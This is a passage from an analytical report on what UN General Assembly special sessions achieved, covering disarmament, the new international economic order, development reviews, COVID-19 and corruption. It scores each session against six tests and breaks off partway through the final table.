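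In the second session's Concluding Document, governments acknowledged that the 1978 programme "remains largely unimplemented". A speaker in the general debate had said that yearly arms spending had risen by more than $200 billion since 1978 and that there were some 40,000 nuclear warheads. Governments unanimously reaffirmed the 1978 text, agreed to hold a third session, raised the number of fellowships from 20 to 25 and launched a World Disarmament Campaign to inform the public. Peace Magazine's *Uncertain Prospects for UNSSOD III* later judged that the campaign had achieved only modest success.

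The Soviet Union also used the session to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Other delegations had no part in drafting this promise, and Russia withdrew it in 1993.

### The march of 12 June 1982

Five days after the second session opened, up to a million people marched through New York to Central Park to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. The march was one of the largest political demonstrations in American history. Sweden's delegate, Inga Thorsson, called the session a catalyst for the popular movement.

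The session gave the marchers a date and a place, but their movement already existed. Western Europe had seen huge protests in 1981 against new American missiles, and American campaigners had been calling since 1980 for both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. There is also little sign that the marchers influenced the session. Delegates had a draft resolution calling for such a freeze, but they deferred it to the autumn session with the rest of their unfinished business. The Assembly then voted to adopt it, despite American opposition.

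Kittani said the problem was the gap between what people wanted and what their governments were willing to do. Most diplomats at the UN had instructions from their capitals that no march in New York could change within four weeks. Protests can put pressure on elected leaders, though, and historians still argue about how far those of the early 1980s softened Ronald Reagan's policy towards Moscow.

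### A better climate and another failure in 1988

The third session opened on 31 May 1988, when world tension was much lower than it had been in 1982. Reagan was in Moscow that day for a summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and a treaty abolishing a whole class of US and Soviet missiles took effect the next day. If tension had been the main obstacle in 1982, the third session should have gone well.

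The third session ended on 26 June 1988 without an agreed document. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the Soviet Union and developing countries wanted a more ambitious text than the United States and some of its allies would accept. Delegates never voted on a text. The disputes included weapons in space and the nuclear programmes of Israel and South Africa. American officials were making progress directly with Moscow and had little reason to let 157 other governments set the terms.

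In Peace Magazine's *UNSSOD III*, a Canadian special adviser at the session recalls that the advisers' biggest thrill was drafting a clause with New Zealanders on making more use of women's expertise. The clause was lost with everything else because the consensus rule gave delegates no way to keep the parts that nobody opposed. The session did not agree on the Comprehensive Programme either. Members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva committee's name since 1984, still disagreed over the draft when states were preparing for the session.

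### What the superpowers did without the Assembly

The missile treaty that took effect in June 1988 owed very little to the special sessions. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in all. The dispute began when the Soviet Union deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe and NATO decided in 1979 to deploy its own in response. Talks opened in November 1981, seven months before the second special session, and no Assembly body took part. The Soviet Union walked out in 1983, returned in 1985 and signed the treaty under Gorbachev in December 1987.

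The 1978 session had encouraged talks of this kind in general terms. It had also urged the United States and the Soviet Union to finish a treaty on long-range weapons. They signed it in 1979, but they had been negotiating it since 1972. In both cases the two countries would very probably have acted the same way without the Assembly.

The same is true of most of the disarmament that followed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. Nearly all of the reduction came from treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, and from cuts that each side made on its own as the Cold War ended.

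Bilateral talks cover only what the two sides choose to discuss. In 1978, states without nuclear weapons had asked for a test ban and a chemical weapons treaty. The Geneva forum mattered more for these because both needed many more countries to take part.

### Two treaties, then thirty years of deadlock

The Geneva forum completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Governments had called the treaty one of their most urgent tasks in 1978. By 2023, the countries that declared stockpiles had destroyed them all. The special session brought more countries into the talks and added political pressure for a treaty. But the talks had begun years earlier, and they succeeded only after the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in the late 1980s.

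The forum then negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests. In August 1996 India refused to accept the text, and under the consensus rule one refusal was enough to block it. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly in New York, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Of these, India has not signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified.

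The Conference on Disarmament has not completed a treaty since. It needs consensus even for its yearly programme of work. In 2009 members agreed on a programme that included talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan then kept the talks from starting because it feared being left permanently behind India.

The old forum already worked by consensus, and in 1978 the Assembly wrote that rule into the new forum's mandate. Governments soon saw that members could use the rule to block new working groups. During the 1982 session, some suggested that members pledge not to do this, but the suggestion was never adopted.

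The rule is only part of the explanation. The old forum had the same rule and, according to the General Accounting Office, had helped to produce five treaties. After that, more countries with opposed interests gained seats, and the two superpowers no longer ran the proceedings together. A vote could have let the other countries begin negotiating, but it could not have forced Pakistan to stop producing nuclear material. Supporters of several later treaties, including the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, were able to begin by leaving Geneva altogether.

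The Disarmament Commission has also had long unproductive periods. It agreed guidelines on verification and on building confidence between states in the 1980s, and on nuclear-weapon-free zones in 1999, but then produced no recommendations until 2017. In April 2026 it suspended its opening meeting because the United States objected to having emerging technology on the agenda (Flatoff, 2026, *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*). The American delegation argued that the commission was the wrong place for the subject and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance".

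### Waiting for a fourth session

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly has been calling for a fourth disarmament session since 1995. It set up working groups in 2003 and 2007 to settle the purpose of such a session, but neither could agree. A third group, under Fernando Luque of Ecuador, reached consensus in 2017 on objectives and an agenda, but could not agree on creating a preparatory committee and passed that question back to the Assembly.

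Governments have continued to endorse a fourth special session on disarmament without acting on it. In the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration of September 2024, they recommended work that could support preparations. The Assembly then adopted another resolution, *Convening of the 4th special session of the General Assembly*. The International Peace Bureau's *Civil Society Statement on Calling for the Commencement of Preparations*, backed by 175 civil society representatives, asked states to stop procrastinating. When the United Nations advertised an event on the sessions' legacy for 3 March 2026, it gave the date of the fourth session as "TBD". Governments do not appear to have set a date or formed a preparatory committee since.

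A simple majority could call a fourth session at any time, and the non-aligned states and their supporters have that majority. They presumably hesitate because they want the nuclear powers to attend and accept the result, and because the 1982 and 1988 sessions ended without agreement.

### The six tests

| Test | 1978 | 1982 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dated commitment | Failed on weapons, passed on machinery | Failed | Failed |
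| Agreement of the states that matter most | Failed: China and France objected to central passages | Failed, apart from reaffirming 1978 | Failed |
| New money | Failed: 20 fellowships | Failed: five more | Failed |
| A new or changed institution | Passed | Failed: a publicity campaign | Failed |
| Regular reporting | Partly passed: the new bodies report each year, but governments need not report what they have done | Nothing added | Nothing added |
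| Measurable change in the problem | Arms spending rose; a small share of the credit for the later chemical weapons treaty | None | None |

### Is a lasting statement of principles a result in itself?

Defenders of the 1978 session argue that it produced the world's only agreed doctrine on disarmament. When the second session failed, the Dutch delegate called the 1978 document a near-miracle, and even governments that had ignored it would not disown it.

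The 1978 document is still in use. The United Nations' *Section 4 Disarmament*, a programme plan for 2026, cites it as one source of the disarmament office's mandate. Governments decided in 1978 that the Assembly should put a review of the document's implementation on its agenda every year, and it still does. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) appeared under that item last July. Since 1978, states have created nuclear-weapon-free zones in the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia, in line with the document's principle that countries in a region should agree on such zones freely.

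Much of this is better evidence that the document survived than that it had influence. African governments had declared their wish for a nuclear-free continent in 1964, and Latin America had its treaty by 1967, so the idea of nuclear-free zones did not depend on the session. The principles did not restrain the nuclear powers either, since both superpowers added weapons in the years after endorsing them. At best, the document gave weaker states an agreed text to quote against stronger ones, which has some value in diplomacy but did not reduce any arsenal by itself.

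Because states still cite the 1978 session's Final Document, its mistakes can last too. Speaking about its turn to chair the Conference on Disarmament in January 2026, Mongolia told the United Nations that the session had recognised the conference as the single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. The same paragraph of the Final Document requires the conference to work by consensus, so any member that wants to keep the deadlock can cite the session's authority.

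## What came of the sessions on the world economy and on earlier UN summits?

On the world economy, as on disarmament, most states wanted something that only a few could deliver. But in 1974 developing countries thought they had found some leverage. Between October 1973 and January 1974, the oil exporters had raised the price of oil from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Countries that exported copper, bauxite or coffee hoped to raise their prices in a similar way.

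On 30 January 1974 Algeria asked for a special session on raw materials and development. The US Department of State's *Airgram A–4568 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* (1974), a confidential report, attributes the request to President Houari Boumediene's wish to shift attention from the oil price, which was hurting poor importers too, to raw materials in general. At the time, the United States was about to host a conference of oil consumers, and France wanted a UN conference on energy. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, called the session "a lousy idea" but decided not to object, according to the department's *Editorial Note* on the preparations.

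The session opened on 9 April, ten weeks after the request. Delegates in New York from the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries that by then had about 100 members, wrote the drafts. They drew mostly on demands the group had been making in UN trade talks since 1964. The drafts did not mention the countries that could no longer afford their imports.

### What the majority asked for in 1974

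In the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974), governments noted that developing countries had 70% of the world's people and 30% of its income. They listed 20 principles, of which these caused the most trouble:

- every state's full sovereignty over its natural resources, including the right to nationalise foreign-owned companies
- a "just and equitable" relationship between the prices of developing countries' exports and imports
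- a role for associations of producers, such as the oil exporters' OPEC
- compensation for peoples whose resources colonial rulers, foreign occupiers or apartheid governments had exploited.

A ten-part Programme of Action accompanied the Declaration. It covered trade, the monetary system, industry and technology, and called for codes of conduct for multinational companies. The last part set up a Special Programme, with a new UN fund, for the countries hit hardest by rising prices.

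### Adopted without a vote or an agreement

Delegates spent most of the session on a first reading, which left about four working days for serious bargaining over 14 pages of text. The Group of 77 had enough votes to pass any text it wanted, but it preferred consensus and offered to let Western governments record long reservations in return. The United States, Britain and West Germany still threatened to oppose the texts, so a few hours before the session ended the group agreed not to describe them as a consensus. The Assembly then adopted both texts without a vote.

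The UN General Assembly's *2229th Plenary Meeting* (1974) records the objections that immediately followed. The American ambassador, John Scali, denied that there was any consensus and said that "the steamroller is not the vehicle for solving vital, complex problems". His most serious complaint was that the new Declaration asserted a state's right to nationalise foreign property but left out the duty to pay appropriate compensation under international law, which the Assembly had agreed to in 1962. West Germany objected to fixed relationships between prices, France reserved its position on monetary reform, and Canada said it would have abstained on the Programme of Action if it had been put to a separate vote.

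Other rich countries were friendlier. Finland gave the Declaration its unreserved support, and Sweden called the session a milestone. The French ambassador thanked the majority for not using its numbers, saying that the structures of world trade "cannot be changed by simple votes".

The poorest countries gained little from the session itself. The United States had proposed a target of $4 billion in emergency aid over 18 months, which the Group of 77 refused to consider. But Kissinger had told his staff that the plan involved no new request for American money, and the US Treasury was reluctant to support it. The majority instead created a UN fund, which attracted few contributions and closed within a few years.

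The session also made it harder for states to agree on a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. They had been narrowing their differences, and many expected to adopt the Charter by consensus. After the session, developing countries held to the new principles on natural resources and foreign investment. The Assembly adopted the Charter in December 1974 by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among the six that voted against it.

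### Why the 1975 session was friendlier

The next session, from 1 to 16 September 1975, was already scheduled when Algeria made its request. This time the United States prepared early. In June Kissinger told his staff that he wanted to hold the industrial countries together and "to split the Third World", according to the US Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the session. He thought a lofty tone and practical offers would achieve this better than defending free markets.

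The result was one long resolution, which the Department of State Bulletin reprinted in October 1975. Rich countries reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's target of giving 0.7% of gross national product in aid by 1980. They agreed that their lower tariffs for developing countries should not lapse after ten years as planned. Governments also sent several disputed ideas to other bodies for study or negotiation, including stockpiles to steady commodity prices and a formula linking export prices to import prices.

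The United States still recorded reservations. It did not accept that the world was setting up a "new international economic order", and it rejected the aid target and the price formula. Even so, Vereinte Nationen (1975), a German journal on the UN, called the session a turning point in relations between rich and poor countries.

The better atmosphere did not lead to more generous aid. Rich countries gave about 0.35% of their gross national product in both 1975 and 1980, half of what they had promised to aim for.

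### How three governments stopped the 1980 session

By 1980 developing countries wanted to negotiate on energy, trade, raw materials, development and finance in a single process, which diplomats called "global negotiations". The special session of 25 August to 15 September had to settle the procedure for these talks.

Governments disagreed about which body would make the final decisions. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, a member's votes depend largely on its financial stake, so rich countries control most decisions. The Group of 77 wanted a central conference in New York, where all states would have equal standing. The American government feared that such a conference would reopen agreements made in the specialised bodies. Negotiators strengthened the draft's consensus rule, which would have protected the United States from being outvoted, but the American government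 still refused to accept the draft.

At the end, all delegations except the United States, Britain and West Germany were ready to accept the procedure, according to the closing record (UN General Assembly, 1980). A British minister told Parliament that the text did not sufficiently protect the UN's specialised agencies (Hansard, 1980).

These governments lost very little by refusing. The US Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the session quotes an official who expected a breakdown to sour the atmosphere at the UN but do little or no harm to relations with individual countries, and perhaps even help at home. President Jimmy Carter wrote "Hold firm" in the margin of a report on the talks. In 1981, under Ronald Reagan, the United States asked for another delay, according to the UN General Assembly. Leaders of 22 countries discussed the idea at a summit in Cancún that October, but the negotiations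 never began.

The 1980 session produced a development strategy for the decade and one fairly clear change in policy. Canada's foreign minister said the session had led his government to look harder at its aid budget, which had been shrinking as a share of the economy. He promised that Canada would raise aid to 0.5% of national product by the middle of the decade and do its best to reach 0.7% by the end. Canada gave about 0.5% in the mid-1980s but has never reached 0.7%.

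The Assembly held another session on the world economy in April 1990, after a debt crisis had forced many developing countries to seek help from the IMF. Governments adopted by consensus a declaration that put much of the responsibility for growth on each country's own policies. The declaration was easier to agree on because its demands on rich countries were much smaller than those in the 1974 texts.

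### What survived

| Demand of the 1970s | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Lower tariffs for developing countries | Still common, through schemes that began in 1971 |
| Stockpiles to steady commodity prices | A fund agreed in 1980 and opened in 1989, much smaller than planned; one major new price agreement, on rubber |
| Payments when export earnings fall | A European scheme and a larger IMF facility, both since closed |
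| Export prices linked to import prices | Studied but never adopted |
| Freedom to nationalise | Widely used in the 1970s; many later investment treaties require compensation |
| Codes of conduct for multinationals and for technology transfer | Talks abandoned |
| More say in the IMF and World Bank | Small increases; the United States can still block major IMF decisions |

The sessions deserve only part of the credit for the items that survived. European countries had introduced tariff preferences three years before Algeria's request. They negotiated the payments scheme directly with former colonies and signed it in February 1975. The September 1975 resolution probably helped most with the commodity fund, because in it the Assembly told the UN's trade conference to make decisions on the subject at its next meeting.

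The idea that poorer countries should have lighter obligations also lasted, and governments have written it into trade and climate agreements. Sneyd (2023) reports in *The New International Economic Order Stumbled Before. Will It Succeed This Time?* that delegates from more than 25 countries met in Havana in January 2023 to revive the larger programme. But the essay *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization* calls the original a political failure and points out that the world economy moved towards freer markets instead.

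### Power or bad economics?

One explanation for the failure is that rich countries defeated the programme. Svetličič (2022) quotes the historian Nils Gilman, who blames a deliberate strategy by northern leaders, made worse by southern governments' own choices. Kissinger's remarks in June 1975 support this view. Nicholls (2019) argues that experiments in a new order were very nearly launched, which fits the 1980 session, where only three governments blocked the start of negotiations. But starting them would not have guaranteed a result, since the same three could have blocked consensus later.

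Many economists and officials thought the programme would have failed anyway. Suppose a formula tied the price of copper to the price of machinery, and machinery went up by 20%. Copper would have to go up by 20% too, even if demand had not risen. Buyers would switch to aluminium, mines would produce more, and somebody would have to buy the surplus or limit production. Rich copper exporters such as Canada would also benefit, while poor countries that imported raw materials would pay more.

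An American task force concluded in August 1975 that fixing commodity prices was an inefficient way to transfer money to poor countries. It was less dismissive of stockpiles. In one preliminary simulation, a stockpile reduced price swings at a low running cost but required a lot of capital. The task force was defending American interests, but Sweden, which supported the programme's aims, also doubted that a specific link between prices was feasible. In October 1985 the International Tin Council, which had been buying tin to support the price, ran out of money.

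The economic objections are convincing on the price formula, which would probably have failed even with every government's support. They don't explain why rich countries refused to give more aid or share more votes in the IMF, since both changes were workable. A majority in the Assembly can adopt a text despite the doubts of the states that would have to carry it out, but it can't make them do so. That also matters for AI, on which recent Assembly votes have split.

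### Reviewing old promises, 1997 to 2002

After 1990 the Assembly held no more special sessions on the world economic order. In the seven review sessions between 1997 and 2002, governments mostly measured progress against promises made at earlier UN conferences and argued over whether to strengthen or weaken those promises. At the 2000 session on women, for example, much of the dispute was about whether to keep the language on reproductive rights from a conference five years earlier.

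Some reviews added new goals. At the 2000 session on social development, held in Geneva, governments backed the aim of halving the share of people in extreme poverty by 2015. The session helped spread an idea that was already circulating among donor governments. World leaders adopted the same aim at the UN's Millennium Summit that September, and it became one of the best-known UN targets.

### Five years after the Earth Summit

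At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted Agenda 21, a plan for economic growth that does less damage to the environment. More than 50 presidents and prime ministers came to New York in June 1997 to review it.

Governments acknowledged that population growth was slowing, people were living longer, and treaties on climate, biodiversity and desertification had come into force. But greenhouse gas emissions and waste were still increasing, and forests, fish stocks and fresh water were under growing pressure. Governments concluded that, overall, trends were worse than in 1992.

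Funding was the most contentious issue. At Rio, most rich countries had reaffirmed the target of giving 0.7% of gross national product in aid, but their average had fallen from 0.34% in 1992 to 0.27% in 1995.

Leaders had meant to issue a political statement, but negotiators failed to agree on one. Developing countries wanted firm promises of money, while many rich countries wanted to concentrate on new environmental commitments. Negotiators instead put six short paragraphs at the front of a longer programme of work. The European Union did not get the specific climate target or the forest treaty it wanted. Governments set up a forum to continue discussing forests and promised that every country would have a national strategy for sustainable development by 2002, but only about 85 countries had one by then.

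The session could record the fall in aid but not reverse it. Finance ministries were cutting budgets, and the end of the Cold War had removed one motive for giving. Average aid dropped further, to 0.22% in 1997. It recovered only after 2001, when the attacks on New York changed American policy and donors made new pledges at a conference on development finance in Monterrey, Mexico.

The official admission of failure was still of some use, because campaigners could quote it and no government could claim that the Rio promises were on course. But donors that had cut their aid faced no penalty and did not have to present a plan to restore it.

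### The 2002 session on children

The session on children, from 8 to 10 May 2002, also reviewed an earlier summit. In 1990, leaders had promised to cut the death rate among children under five by a third by 2000, but it fell by less than a fifth. Governments responded at the session by setting new goals with deadlines in *A World Fit for Children*. The results below are approximate.

| Goal | Deadline | Result |
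|---|---|---|
| Death rate of children under five down by a third | 2010 | Down by about a third |
| Deaths of women from pregnancy and childbirth down by a third | 2010 | Rate down by about a quarter |
| Measles deaths down by half | 2005 | Down by about 60% since 1999 |
| World certified free of polio | 2005 | Missed, with about 2,000 cases that year |
| Half as many children of primary age out of school | 2010 | Down by about 40% |

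The first result is impressive compared with the earlier trend. About 93 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990, 76 in 2000 and 52 in 2010. If the rate had kept falling at the pace of the 1990s, it would have been about 62 in 2010. With more than 130 million births a year, the difference is well over a million deaths annually.

Other factors deserve most of the credit for the faster decline in child deaths. In 2000 governments had already adopted a more ambitious goal, to cut child deaths by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. The vaccine alliance Gavi was also founded in 2000, and the campaign that brought down measles deaths began in 2001. Mosquito nets, AIDS treatment and economic growth in Asia also helped. The session may have kept ministries' attention on these goals, but there is little sign that it sped up the decline.

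Conditions were also much better than in 1997. Vaccines and bed nets are cheap, no powerful group loses money when a child gets them, and progress is easy to count. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, had offices in most poor countries and had been running household surveys there since the mid-1990s to track the goals of the 1990 summit. Where governments disagreed, they weakened the text. For example, the United States, the Vatican and several Islamic countries opposed wording on reproductive health services because they thought it might include abortion, and negotiators removed it.

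### The six tests

| Test | 1974 | 1975 | 1980 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dated commitment | Failed | Partly passed: aid target for 1980 | Failed on global negotiations | Partly passed: national strategies by 2002 | Passed |
| Agreement of the states that matter most | Failed | Partly passed: American reservations | Failed | Failed on money and climate | Mostly passed |
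| New money | Failed: an almost empty fund | Partly passed: support for an IMF trust fund already under discussion | Partly passed: Canada's pledge | Failed: aid kept falling | Partly passed: a nutrition alliance with $50 million from the Gates Foundation |
| A new or changed institution | Failed: the fund soon closed | Partly passed: a push for the commodity fund | Failed | Partly passed: a forum on forests | Partly passed: the nutrition alliance |
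| Regular reporting | Partly passed: reviews by the Assembly | Partly passed | Partly passed | Passed, through yearly UN meetings | Passed, with household surveys |
| Measurable change in the problem | None that can be credited to the session | Little | None | None visible by 2002 | Large, with a small share of the credit |

The nutrition alliance, now called GAIN, works with companies and governments to add vitamins and minerals to staple foods. Its founders launched it at the 2002 session, but they did not need a decision by the Assembly to do so.

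## What did the two latest sessions, on COVID-19 and corruption, achieve?

The COVID-19 session of 2020 moved more slowly than the pandemic, which was getting worse by the week. The corruption session of 2021 shows what a session can add when a specialised body already exists and almost every UN member has already joined a treaty on the subject.

### Almost seven months from proposal to leaders' meeting

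At an online summit on 4 May 2020, President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan, who then chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, suggested a special session on COVID-19. His diplomats submitted the proposal to the UN on 13 May, a majority of members agreed, and the session formally opened on 10 July. Delegations did not meet in person, however, and spent the next two months settling the officers and agenda by email under the silence procedure.

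The first meeting, on 14 September, lasted 20 minutes. The Assembly was about to change presidents, so it voted on who would preside over the session. This was the meeting's only vote. According to the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Thirty-first special session, 1st plenary meeting* (2020), Armenia abstained and asked governments to say what the session would add to pandemic work already under way or planned.

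According to Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *No:401/20, Information of the Press Service Department* (2020), diplomats took about three months to negotiate the arrangements for the COVID-19 session. The Assembly rejected three amendments, described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Hold High-level Special Session*, before approving the arrangements on 5 November by 150 votes to 0. Armenia, Israel and the United States abstained, and 40 members did not vote.

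| Proposed by | Change | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | Add the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) to the opening speakers and, according to Azerbaijan, drop the chair of the non-aligned movement | 2 | 74 | 62 |
| Israel | Reword the references to "observer States" among the speakers | 7 | 118 | 11 |
| United States | Delete a reference to the WHO's "crucial role" | 2 | 125 | 7 |

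None of these was about how to fight the virus. Azerbaijan, whose president chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, was at war with Armenia that week. Palestine was one of the observer states. The Trump administration had given notice in July that it was leaving the WHO. Governments had not put their other quarrels aside during the shared emergency, and they could pursue those quarrels in the talks on arrangements.

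When Azerbaijan proposed the session in May, COVID-19 had killed about 300,000 people by official counts. By the time leaders spoke, on 3 December, it had killed 1.5 million, and another 70,000 were dying each week. Britain had approved its first COVID-19 vaccine the day before. The WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, told the session that researchers had gone from the virus's genetic sequence to a vaccine in about 320 days. The Assembly had taken 204 days to go from the proposal to the leaders' meeting. Opening the session, the Assembly's president, Volkan Bozkir, called it "overdue".

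The closure of UN headquarters explains some of the delay, but most of it came from organising a special session. The Assembly could evidently act within weeks through its regular session. On 2 April, three weeks after the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, it adopted a resolution on global solidarity against the disease, and on 20 April it adopted another on access to medicines and vaccines. On 11 September it passed a much broader one, with only the United States and Israel voting against, as Health Policy Watch reported in *United Nations General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling For Holistic COVID-19 Response*.

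### Speeches, panels and an appeal for $28 billion

Each leader had five minutes, and most sent recorded videos, which their ambassadors introduced in the hall. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them that the international effort to supply vaccines, tests and treatments was $28 billion short, including $4.3 billion needed within two months, according to the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Thirty-first special session, 2nd plenary meeting* (2020). The $28 billion was about a quarter of 1% of the $11 trillion in stimulus spending that the Group of 20 large economies had announced for themselves.

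The second day had three expert panels, on the UN's response, vaccines and economic recovery. Uğur Şahin of BioNTech described how his company had switched from cancer research to a COVID-19 vaccine. David Beasley, head of the World Food Programme, warned that the number of people "marching towards starvation" had doubled to 270 million, according to the United Nations' *Amid Threat of Catastrophic Global Famine, COVID-19 Response Must Prioritize Food Security*.

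So many governments wanted to speak that the Assembly added a third day, 14 December. Berer (2020), who followed all three days, counts some 129 speeches in her blog post *31st Special Session of the UN General Assembly*. She found the panels excellent. Six campaign groups had recorded statements, but organisers showed only three, near the end of the last day. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Turkey then closed the session with angry statements against one another.

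### Why the session adopted no declaration

The COVID-19 session produced no political declaration, plan of action or resolution. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Index to Proceedings of the General Assembly* (2021) lists twelve numbered decisions, all procedural, on unpaid contributions, credentials, officers, the agenda and the timing of the debate.

Governments never planned to negotiate a text at the COVID-19 session, so it was not a failed negotiation like those at the later disarmament sessions. In the November resolution on arrangements, the UN General Assembly's *Special session of the General Assembly in response to the coronavirus disease* (2020), they asked only for an "informal factual summary" by the Assembly's president. El Salvador objected that the paragraph requesting this summary should be action-oriented.

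Governments did not give their reasons, but some are easy to guess. They had already adopted a broad resolution in September, and a second text would have reopened the same arguments, especially with the United States over the WHO. They also had only four weeks left after settling the arrangements, and no preparatory body. The diplomats who might have drafted a declaration had spent the autumn working on the list of speakers.

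In May 2021, five months after leaders had met on the same subject, the independent panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19 recommended that the Assembly adopt a political declaration on strengthening the international system, according to Global Issues' *Countries urged to develop pandemic preparedness and response treaty* (2021). The Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics at a high-level meeting in 2023.

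### COVAX was already running

COVAX, the most important international scheme for sharing vaccines, did not come from the Assembly. It was part of a wider effort that the WHO, the European Commission and France launched in April 2020, before Azerbaijan had proposed a session. COVAX bought vaccines jointly, with donors paying for the poorest countries, and at first aimed to cover 20% of each country's population. By December, 189 countries and economies were taking part.

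Many speakers at the session called vaccines a "global public good", but rich countries were also buying them directly from manufacturers. According to Berer, the BBC reported on 9 December, before the session had closed, that campaigners had found that rich countries with 14% of the world's people had bought 53% of the most promising vaccines. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate each Canadian five times. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022, when many people in rich countries had already received three doses.

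The purchase contracts were in place by December, and the Assembly had no power to cancel them. But governments could have used the COVID-19 session to negotiate a promise to release surplus doses by a set date, or a schedule for filling the $28 billion gap, and campaigners could then have measured each country against it. This might not have worked, but the 2001 AIDS session at least gave donors an occasion to announce money and a text that named a sum, and the COVID-19 session had no such text.

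In his speech, Guterres also called for a new issue of the International Monetary Fund's reserve assets, which would give poor countries more money to spend. The IMF's members approved one worth $650 billion in August 2021. The new Biden administration had dropped its predecessor's opposition, which was probably decisive.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The best evidence for the session's influence is a speech by Charles Michel, then president of the European Council. He told the Assembly on 3 December that he would "launch a concrete proposal" for an international treaty on pandemics (Michel, *Statement by the President of the European Council*, 2020). The treaty would cover monitoring, research, alerts and access to vaccines. But he had announced the idea at a forum in Paris the month before, as EU Reporter noted in *Michel champions new international treaty on pandemics*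 (2021), and he wanted governments to negotiate the treaty at the WHO.

The WHO's assembly opened a special session on 29 November 2021 to start negotiations on a pandemic treaty, according to Agence Europe's *World Health Assembly, Charles Michel reiterates EU's preference for a binding treaty*. The assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. Unlike the General Assembly's session on COVID-19, the WHO's had a specific task, and the negotiations continued after it ended.

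No country has been able to sign the agreement yet. Governments postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have fast, easy access to the data, because early release of the coronavirus genome sped up vaccine development. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive the vaccines and drugs developed from the data they share. Some of them propose a database open only to users who sign contracts with the WHO. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) sets out both positions, although its headline is wrong about the signing.

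Governments have held nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without agreeing on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and three more rounds are due between January and March 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. In November 2026 they recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the WHO's assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

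The General Assembly has returned to the subject of pandemics, with less agreement than before. It was due to approve a new declaration by consensus at a high-level meeting on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other states objected. On 12 October it adopted the text by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions and Argentina, Israel and the United States voting against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*.

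Even supporters of the declaration were lukewarm about its contents. In *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration*, the campaign coalition Friends of the High-Level Meeting on PPPR points out that the declaration acknowledges a gap of about $15 billion a year in preparedness funding but contains few measurable or dated commitments.

### What the Assembly offered that the WHO could not

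The WHO's assembly consists mostly of health ministers. The special session brought in presidents, prime ministers and the heads of agencies that deal with hunger, refugees, jobs and debt. This breadth was useful because much of the pandemic's damage came from lost income and closed schools. For example, a small island state could describe its bankrupt tourist industry to an audience that included its creditors.

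But the session gave none of these agencies an instruction or a budget. Finance ministries decided on debt relief in the Group of 20 and the IMF, and health ministries negotiated the treaty in Geneva. The session's breadth would have mattered more if governments had used the meeting to agree on which body would do what, or on who would pay for what.

### Corruption: a session on top of a treaty

Before the Assembly called a special session on corruption, the UN Convention against Corruption already required the states that had joined it to outlaw bribery and embezzlement, help with one another's investigations and return stolen assets. Those states also held a conference every two years and reviewed one another's laws.

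The treaty's conference had negotiated the political declaration in advance, so the declaration's adoption was on the agenda of the session's first meeting, on 2 June 2021 (UN General Assembly, *General Assembly official records, 32nd special session*, 2021). The conference's specialists know the treaty, so they are unlikely to write a declaration that contradicts it, and they can return to the text at their next conference. The COVID-19 session had no such body to prepare a declaration and produced no text.

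The drawback is that such a session can hardly go further than the treaty body would have gone alone. If most governments want every country to publish a register of who really owns its companies, but a few refuse, those few can block the idea in the conference. They can also keep it out of the declaration, which needs the conference's consent. If nobody refuses, the conference can adopt the idea without a special session. The Assembly could have avoided this by having a new committee in New York draft the declaration, or by allowing a vote, but it would then have risked a text that the treaty's own members disowned.

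A special session can still help in this situation. Presidents pay more attention to the General Assembly than to a technical conference, and a fixed date can prompt governments to pass national laws sooner. The Assembly also includes the few states outside the treaty and can direct other parts of the UN. These effects depend on what governments do around the session.

The corruption session can't be credited with anything the treaty already required, though it may have led some governments to act sooner. The Assembly's largest contribution on corruption was starting the treaty negotiations, which did not require a special session.

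### The six tests

Several questions about what the corruption session achieved have to stay open, because the answers depend on how far its declaration went beyond the convention and what governments did about the parts that were new.

| Test | COVID-19, 2020 | Corruption, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and dated commitment | Failed: no declaration | Open: only commitments beyond the treaty would count |
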